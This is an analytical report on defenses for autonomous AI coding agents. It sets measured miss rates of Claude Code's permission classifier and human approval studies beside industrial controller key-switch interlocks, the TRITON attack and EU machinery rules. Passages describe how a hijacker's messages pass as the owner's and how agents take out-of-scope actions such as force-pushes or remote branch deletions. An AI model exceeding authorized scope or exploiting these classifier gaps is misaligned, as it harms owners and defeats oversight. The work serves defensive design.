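Researchers can measure how often people approve harmful requests only if they know in advance which requests are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study the testers knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes the same pattern as a hypothesis for future research.

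Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total blocked to only 943, or 89.6%.

The testers were in much the same position as the owner of a hijacked agent, because an unexpected command appeared during ordinary work. If owners also refuse only 13.6% of such commands, the illustrative monthly risk is 0.86% instead of 0.3%. But owners may well do better, because the testers were using a test environment and code that wasn't theirs, so they had less reason to worry about damage. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

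People were far more careful in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Of these participants, 21% allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was traveling, while 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport.

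A second group answered only ten prompts because a model had already reviewed the 18 actions and let eight run. The ten included all seven actions that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of those seven, so fewer prompts didn't make people more careful. However, 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may not be enough to tire anyone.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Of the three options, "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant asked about actions that went too far, they approved two-thirds of them. After statistical adjustment, this group's blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve every action. Letting owners write their own rules therefore doesn't help much if most of the rules only postpone the decision.

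Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they saw each action described in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money, and because the session was short. The unwanted actions in Yan's experiment were also milder, so the two refusal rates don't measure quite the same thing. Neither experiment involved an actual intruder, and the people in both were awake and looking at the screen.

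The table applies each rate to the made-up 1% monthly chance of a hijack, with one attempt per hijack.

| Who answers the prompts | Harmful requests stopped | Monthly chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The owner, with the invented rate** | 70% | 0.30% |
| **The owner, if as careful as Yan's per-action group** | 59.6% | 0.40% |
| **The owner, if as careful as Anthropic's testers** | 13.6% | 0.86% |
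| **The owner, if as careful as those testers after 50 prompts** | About 5% | 0.95% |
| **The intruder, or nobody** | 0% | 1% |

### How Claude Code's classifier decides

A classifier doesn't tire. In Anthropic's experiment, its block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

In auto mode, a probe scans web pages, files and command output for text that seems intended to hijack the agent, and adds a warning to any it finds before the agent reads it. The classifier then reviews the agent's proposed actions in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

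Adding the second stage reduces false alarms but lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. The share of real dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool requests (except simple reads and searches) and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, where hostile text from a web page or file would appear.

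The classifier checks each action against its block rules and their exceptions, then considers what the user authorized. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier should stop it from deleting branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their laptop.

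### Measured misses and false alarms

Estimates of the classifier's miss rate range from under 6% to 54%, largely because researchers have counted different things as misses.

Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 real actions that employees had refused or someone had later flagged. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, a user's request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

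Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

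Independent researchers have found more gaps. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested five permission systems on everyday tasks such as paying rent. They submitted actions the task didn't need to each system, whether or not an agent would have proposed them. Auto mode would have allowed every action required for 74 of 581 attacks, or 13%, the highest share of the five. But in a subset of the tests, it also refused the smallest share of legitimate actions, about 1% to 3%.

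Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the highest miss rates in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 software maintenance tasks with deliberately vague limits, such as a request to delete old files with no mention of whose. The agents' permission checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond the intended limits, and blocked 37%, 10% and 31% of legitimate actions. In this sample, no checker was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a legitimate one.

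| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Cases | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: real dangerous actions** | 52 | 17% | Not tested |
| **Anthropic: synthetic data theft** | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not tested |
| **Anthropic: employees' ordinary actions** | 10,000 | Not tested | 0.4% |
| **Anthropic: dangerous commands shown to testers** | 1,053 | 11% | Not tested |
| **Anthropic: Apollo Research's attacks, after changes** | Not given | 7% | Not given |
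| **Sharma and colleagues** | 581 attacks, 316 legitimate actions | 13% | 1–3% |
| **Yang and colleagues** | 24 out-of-scope actions, 52 legitimate ones | 54% | 37% |

The high rates in the study by Yang and colleagues are partly due to the vague requests. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions, misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20–26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code. False blocks fell to 2% or 3%. Anthropic had warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous.

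A stronger model didn't solve the problem. Misses stayed about the same in Qwen Code and rose slightly in Codex. In Claude Code they fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any second-stage requests, which Claude Code treats as a block. Clear limits weren't always enough either. In one run, Codex's checker rated authorization low for 30 medium-risk actions but still approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the possible damage small or reversible.

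Even the lowest false-alarm rate, 0.4%, is noticeable in an overnight job. An agent that takes 1,000 ordinary actions would have about four blocked by mistake. The agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm disrupts the job much less than it would if the job had to wait for a person.

### A hijacker's orders look like the owner's

None of the miss rates above measures whether the classifier can detect an intruder using the owner's channel. Anthropic's design suggests that it can't, because the classifier treats any message in the user's place in the conversation as coming from the user.

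Sharma and colleagues found direct evidence of this while checking their method. In their main test, they put the requests for actions in the agent's background instructions, and the classifier allowed some actions and blocked others. When they put the same requests in the user's message, it allowed every action. They don't say how many actions they tested this way, and the actions took place in a simulated bank, office and travel service. Still, a hijacker's orders would also arrive as user messages.

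Anthropic describes a similar problem with agents that delegate work. A helper agent receives its task from the main agent as though a user had written it, so every task "looks fully authorized" to a classifier that sees only the helper's conversation. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still visible. With a hijacked phone, there is no earlier request from the real owner to compare with the hijacker's.

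Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The hostile text in those tests came from material the agent read, which the classifier never sees. The models themselves also seem to account for most of the resistance, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 6% with automatic review, so review made a bigger difference there.

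A hijacker can also send a message that lifts restrictions the owner stated earlier, such as "don't push", even though the agent can't lift them on its own judgment.

According to Anthropic, a user can get past the blocks that no message can clear only by leaving auto mode and answering the permission prompt. Someone with a connected phone can do both. After repeated blocks, Claude Code falls back to asking for approval, which the hijacker can also give.

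These blocks would be much stronger if taking a session out of auto mode, or approving an action the classifier had blocked, required someone at the keyboard. The owner could still send new work from the phone, and most of it would run without interruption.

Yang and colleagues recommend stating the agent's limits either in each request or in a lasting policy. A hijacker writes their own requests, so only a lasting policy helps, and only if the hijacker can't edit it and the checker gives it priority over later messages. Claude Code's deny rules meet both conditions if they are in a file that neither the phone nor the agent can change. But they match a command as written, and an agent may get the same result with a different command.

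## How industrial machines tie operating mode to control access

Factories and water plants have run unattended machines on networks for decades. Many of the controllers have a physical key switch that, in the right position, stops anyone on the network from reprogramming the machine, whatever password they have. Industry's experience is therefore the best available evidence on whether a hard interlock between operating mode and access works in practice.

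A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and operates valves, motors and pumps. It runs a stored program many times a second and acts without human approval. An engineer writes the program on an ordinary computer, called an engineering workstation, and usually sends it to the controller over the plant's network.

### Run, Remote and Program on a Rockwell controller

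ControlLogix controllers, made by the US company Rockwell Automation, have a three-position key switch on the front. The industrial security company Dragos explains in *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* that the switch allows five modes, because software can choose among three of them when the switch is at Remote.

| Switch position | Mode | Does the controller operate the equipment? | Can a networked computer edit the program? | Can it change the mode? |
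|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run** | Run | Yes | No | No |
| **Remote** | Remote Run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Remote** | Remote Test | No, it runs the program without controlling anything | Yes | Yes |
| **Remote** | Remote Program | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Program** | Program | No | Yes | No |

When the key switch is set to Run, the controller runs its program but can't be given a new one. In Program, it can be given a new program but can't run it until someone turns the key. Remote is the only position that allows both, and Dragos considers it the most vulnerable because someone could disrupt live equipment without warning.

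An agent in approval-free mode with a phone connected resembles a controller in Remote Run. The Run position suggests an interlock that would let the agent keep working without approval but make it refuse new instructions. The developer would set the overnight task at the keyboard, lock the task, and use the phone only to watch or stop the agent. The four designs considered earlier all restrict the agent's autonomy or who can raise it.

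According to Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode*, Run mode blocks online edits, program downloads and firmware updates. Rockwell advises owners to keep the switch in Run and remove the key during normal operation, and to use Remote or Program only while setting up, maintaining or reprogramming the controller.

Rockwell describes the switch as an addition to login controls. The switch doesn't disconnect the controller from the network, so operators can still read its data and can normally adjust values the program allows them to, such as a target temperature.

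Even this simple switch confuses people. Turning it from Run to Remote leaves the machine running, but turning it from Program to Remote leaves the machine stopped. According to Dragos, technicians who don't know this expect the program to start. To start it without the engineering software, they have to turn the key to Run and then back to Remote.

### Remote has a different meaning on Triconex controllers

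Some plants also have safety controllers, which monitor for dangerous conditions, such as excessive pressure, and shut the process down. Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers have four switch positions:

- **Run** rejects changes to the program and normally to its variables, though the program itself can open a window for outside computers to change values.
- **Remote** lets outside computers change variables but not the program's logic.
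- **Program** lets them change both.
- **Stop** halts the program.

"Remote" therefore allows much less on a Triconex controller than on a Rockwell one, and this affects the safety advice. Dragos' *TRISIS Takeaways* tells Triconex owners to keep the key at Run or Remote. MITRE's *Operating Mode Restriction* gives "run or remote" as examples of suitable positions for industrial controllers in general during normal operation. On a Rockwell controller, however, Remote would let a networked computer replace the program while the machine is running.

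Remote mode also carries risk on a Triconex controller. Dragos warns that attackers can abuse the ability to change variables in this mode, since a safety program may depend on those variables.

Agent mode names can be misleading in the same way, as with Auto and Accept edits in Claude Code. A rule such as "no remote control above Accept edits" would have to specify what each mode permits in each product.

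### The 2017 attack on a safety system

In 2017, attackers reprogrammed Triconex controllers at a petrochemical plant on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, on the website of the Society of Environmental Journalists, identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh. Researchers call the malware TRITON, TRISIS or HatMan. The US government attributes it to a research institute controlled by the Russian government, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

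Rhysider, the host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, interviewed two of the investigators. Their account and the official reports give this sequence:

1. In June, a Triconex controller failed and the plant shut down. The manufacturer examined the controller and found nothing wrong, so the plant restarted.
2. The attackers, connecting from outside, got through the plant's networks to an engineering workstation that could reach the safety controllers.
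3. They checked which controllers had their switch at Program and found six.
4. On the evening of Friday, 4 August, they sent their own code to those controllers.
5. The controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant.

The attack depended on the position of the key switch. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, states that the malware could install itself only if the key was at Program. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) reports that the key was at Program while the plant was operating, and a later Dragos guide concludes that the attack would have failed if the key had been at Run.

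This is strong evidence that the interlock would have stopped this malware that evening, but weaker evidence that it would have stopped the attackers. They had been in the plant's systems since at least June, and could have waited for an engineer to turn the key for a legitimate change, then sent their code from the same workstation.

Turning the key back afterward wouldn't have helped. CISA's *HatMan* (2019) found that once the malware was installed, it accepted the attackers' commands in any switch position, including Run. The controller's own software evidently enforces the physical key's position, so attackers who alter that software can ignore the key. CISA notes that a full reset would remove the malware, because it existed only in the controller's memory.

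An autonomy interlock for agents would have the same weakness. An intruder who gets five minutes with the agent in approval-free mode can install a back door that still works after the agent goes back to asking for approval.

The plant escaped worse harm because of a different safeguard. A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and compare results. CRN's *Safety Concerns Emerge From Triton Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems* quotes the security company FireEye as saying that the controllers shut the process down when the processors' copies of the code failed a validation check. The FBI attributes the failed check to bugs in the malware. The shutdown was therefore partly luck, since better-written malware might have stayed hidden until a real emergency. Some of the affected controllers protected against releases of hydrogen sulfide, a gas that can kill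 within minutes.

### Why the key was at Program

Rhysider reports that the controllers were a ten-minute walk from the control room. To change a program, an engineer had to walk over, turn the key, walk back, send the change, then return to turn the key back. Operators saw daily alarms about keys in the wrong position and cleared them.

Rhysider suspects that owners left the key at Program out of laziness, but they may also have had a practical reason. The industrial security blog titaniumaics (2018) notes that Triconex owners often leave the key there because that position also lets the plant's main control system change values, such as those that temporarily bypass a safety check. Judging by the manual that Dragos quotes, Remote would have allowed the same changes without exposing the program's logic. Owners who only needed to change values remotely may therefore have been allowing more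 access than they needed.

Schneider Electric also emphasizes the customer's mistakes. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, the company's spokesman lists several, including connecting the safety system to a network that outsiders could reach and, "probably most significantly," the position of the key. Schneider has an obvious interest in this explanation, but the government and Dragos reports support what it says about the switch. ICS-CERT also lists two vulnerabilities in Schneider's controller, and CISA found that the protocol for programming it required no authentication.

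### What US agencies advised in 2026

*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI and six other US agencies, describes attacks on controllers that owners had connected directly to the internet. Attackers have disrupted controllers at government, water and energy organizations since at least March 2026. The first version of the advisory, in April, named only Rockwell's controllers. By July, the agencies had also seen attacks on Schneider Electric and Siemens models.

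The attackers rented servers abroad and used the manufacturers' programming software to connect to the controllers. They copied the controllers' programs and changed them, in some cases disabling the logic that shuts equipment down or raises an alarm. They also falsified the data on operators' screens. At one site, they left the normal program in place and added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. A few of the attacks interrupted operations and cost the victims money.

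The attackers used ordinary programming functions on controllers that anyone could reach, much as a stranger could use an open agent's normal features. The agencies say the advisory doesn't concern a new flaw in these products.

The agencies first recommend taking controllers off the public internet. If a controller has a physical mode switch, the owner should also keep it in Run except while loading a change. The agencies recommend multifactor authentication for outside connections too. Their advice therefore combines a closed channel, strong login and a physical interlock.

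In July, the agencies added that owners should check the program before turning the switch to Run, because the switch locks in whatever the controller has loaded. If an attacker has already changed the program, the switch will also block remote repairs. The same precaution would apply to an agent. Before locking it for the night, the developer should check its scheduled tasks, stored instructions, scripts and approved commands, since an intruder could have changed any of them.

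Some controllers have no physical switch and let software change the mode. For these, the agencies recommend programming protection, which limits who can change the controller remotely. This presumably protects less well against a stolen login than a physical switch does.

The advisory doesn't report how the victims had set their switches or how many of the controllers had one. Seven agencies trust the switch enough to recommend it, but the advisory gives no measured success rate. A useful study would compare attacks on exposed controllers of the same model with the switch set to Run and with it set to Remote.

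### Rules for robots and other machinery

A robot's mode switch mainly protects people. A technician who enters a robot's enclosure to adjust it could be killed if a colleague started the robot from another panel. To prevent this, European law has detailed rules on who can control a machine and in which mode.

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) requires that, on a machine with several control positions, using one disables all the others except stop controls. Many agents, such as Copilot CLI, instead act on the first answer they receive.

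If different modes need different protective measures, the directive also requires a mode selector that locks in each position. The selected mode overrides every other mode, but not the emergency stop. European law doesn't require a physical key, even for machines that can kill, because a manufacturer may replace the selector with another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators, such as an access code.

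Some jobs require a machine to move while a guard is open. In that case, the selector must do four things at once:

1. It disables all other control modes.
2. It allows dangerous movements only while the operator keeps holding a control.
3. It allows them only under reduced risk, for example at low speed.
4. It prevents anything that triggers a sensor from starting a dangerous movement.

If a machine can't meet all four conditions, the selector must activate other measures that make the work area safe.

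ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, applies the same ideas in more detail. In the 2011 edition, the usual reduced-speed limit is 250 millimeters a second, slow enough to give a person a chance to move away. The technician uses a handheld controller called a teach pendant and must hold a switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder in a panic stops the robot. While the pendant has control, no other device may start the robot.

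Several of these rules have a plausible counterpart for agents.

| Machinery rule | Possible rule for an agent |
|---|---|
| **One control position shuts out the others, except for stops** | While someone works at the laptop, a phone can watch and stop the agent but can't instruct it |
| **The mode selector locks in position** | Only someone at the laptop, with a separate credential, can change the autonomy level |
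| **With a guard open, movement requires sustained action** | With the sandbox off, the agent works only while a person keeps confirming their presence |
| **The emergency stop works in every mode** | Any connected device can stop the agent, including in approval-free mode |
| **A wireless machine stops when it loses its control signal** | The agent pauses if it loses contact with the person supervising it remotely |

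The emergency stop is the easiest of these to justify for agents. Under the directive, it must work at all times, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Summer Yue's chat messages to OpenClaw did not meet this standard. Under the directive, the emergency stop is also a backup that can't replace other safeguards, which weakens the argument that a remote stop makes approval-free mode safe.

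The requirement to hold down a control is much harder to adapt to AI agents. It works for a technician who spends ten minutes adjusting a robot, but nobody would hold a button all night while an agent runs. A presence check every few hours would be more realistic but much weaker, because an agent can do serious damage between checks.

Universal Robots' PolyScope X lets an owner connect a key switch to the robot and assign it to switch between manual and automatic mode. After that, the teach pendant can't change the mode, and anyone who tries gets a message explaining why.

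But an interlock is only as secure as the setting that turns it on. An owner assigns the switch on a password-protected settings screen, and the same instructions give the default password for owners who haven't set their own. Someone with access to the pendant could presumably use that screen to remove the assignment. People nearby would probably notice, because the change requires a restart, but a change to an agent's settings file would be much harder to notice.

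### The EU's limits on remote supervisors

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It adds rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless warehouse vehicles, which may have nobody nearby to control them.

Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely. From a distance, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only if they can see the area where it is working, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, describes the requirement slightly more narrowly, as remote information and safe remote stopping.

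This is close to the link proposed earlier, which would let an owner watch and stop an agent but not instruct it, except that the supervisor of an industrial machine can also start the machine. Starting it is relatively safe because it resumes a job that its manufacturer has assessed. An agent that resumes after a stop may continue a hijacker's task, so it would be safer to require someone at the laptop to restart it.

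The regulation also partly settles whether unattended systems need a remote link. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. Lawmakers therefore required a narrow remote link for these machines, rejecting both a ban on remote links and unlimited remote control.

These rules do not bind the maker of a coding agent. Under the regulation, machinery generally has at least one moving part, and most information technology equipment is outside its scope. Software can count as a safety component only if it performs a safety function for a product the regulation covers. The rules are useful as a worked-out design that lawmakers have adopted, though industry has little experience with the supervisory function yet.

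### How often people defeat interlocks

Germany's accident insurers published the best-known survey of bypassed machine guards in 2006. They estimated that people had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, some permanently and others only for certain jobs. The figure is approximate because it comes from questionnaires, but even half that rate would be a serious problem for a legally required safeguard.

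Workers usually had practical reasons for bypassing guards. The guards got in the way of setting up a machine, clearing a fault or seeing what the tool was doing, and many machines had no mode suited to these tasks. The insurers wanted manufacturers to provide such modes, and they developed a checklist that compares how easy each task is with the guard working and with it bypassed. If bypassing the guard makes a task much easier, the designer should expect workers to bypass it.

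The same checklist would predict problems with a strict autonomy interlock, because SSH makes it easy to bypass. Classifier review may help in the same way as the insurers' extra modes.

Operators at the Saudi plant cleared the alarms, so a warning may not be enough. MITRE's *Operating Mode Monitoring* recommends an alarm when a controller enters a programming mode, and Schneider Electric recommends one for Triconex. Dragos suggests showing the alarm to the operators who know when maintenance is due, and warns against adding so many alarms that people ignore them. The FBI also recommends regular audits of the physical keys.

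A made-up example shows how much a forgotten key costs. Suppose engineers change a controller's program 12 times a year and need the key at Program for two hours each time. If they always turn it back, the controller is open to changes for 24 hours a year. If they forget three times, and each time nobody notices for two weeks, the total is

9 × 2 + 3 × 336 = 1,026 hours

That is about 43 times as long, and nearly all of it comes from the three lapses. If the controller instead went back to Run automatically after four hours, the total would be only

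9 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 30 hours

Software can make a permission expire automatically, which is hard to do with a key that someone has to turn by hand. A vendor could let a developer combine approval-free mode with remote control for one night, then have the software cancel the permission in the morning. The cancellation wouldn't depend on the developer remembering to do it or responding to an alarm. This would limit the risk from forgotten settings but not from an attack during the night, when the permission would still be active and the developer asleep.

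### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A laptop has no key switch for its agent, and the autonomy level is usually a setting that software can change. A vendor could approximate a key switch by requiring someone to touch a security key at the laptop before the agent enters approval-free mode. Many developers already have a security key, a small USB device that confirms a login when someone touches it.

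The touch would protect the setting only if the agent couldn't alter the program that checks for it or start a second copy without the check. The check, like the setting, would need the protection of an administrator's account. The Triconex malware got around a physical key in a similar way, by changing the software that was supposed to enforce the key's position.

The new EU regulation forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine generates itself as it learns. A comparable rule for agents would be easy to write but difficult to enforce while agents have unrestricted shell access.

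A second difference is that locking a controller's program largely fixes its behavior. In Run, a controller repeats instructions that engineers could read and test beforehand. An agent decides what to do next from whatever it reads, so its actions can vary even when its task is locked. A Run position for agents would stop an intruder on the phone but not a prompt injection.

Machinery law also assumes that someone can list the hazards in advance. The manufacturer must assess how people will use the machine, including foreseeable misuse, and design protection for each hazard. Under the new regulation, an unplanned change that creates a new hazard and requires new protection counts as a "substantial modification". HMS Networks notes that a company that adds a machine to an existing system needs at least a new risk analysis, and may take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the result is more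 dangerous. A coding agent may install a program or connect to a new service several times in a night, too often for anyone to repeat a formal assessment each time.

Reduced speed doesn't transfer well to AI agents either. It protects a technician because a slow robot arm does less damage and is easier to avoid. Slowing an agent gives a person who is watching more time to intervene, but it doesn't reduce the damage from an action such as deleting files. A better equivalent would limit the agent to actions that the owner can undo, such as changes to a copy of the project.

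Robots and agents also differ in where the person at risk is. Local control shuts out remote control on a robot because the technician beside it could be hurt and can see what is happening. With an agent running overnight, the person at risk is the owner, who is often remote, and there may be nobody at the laptop. Giving the laptop's keyboard priority over remote commands protects the owner from a thief with a stolen login, but it can also keep the owner from correcting the agent.

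How much that matters depends on how often the instructions need to change. Dragos notes that safety controllers should need new programs much less often than ordinary controllers, so an engineer can reasonably walk to the machine each time. Anthropic's data on interruptions suggest that people often stop a coding agent to correct it or add missing information. A locked task would suit the developer's job of getting a known set of tests to pass, because the goal is clear and the agent can check its own results. It would suit a vague request much less well, because the developer may not notice an omission until the agent has worked for an hour.
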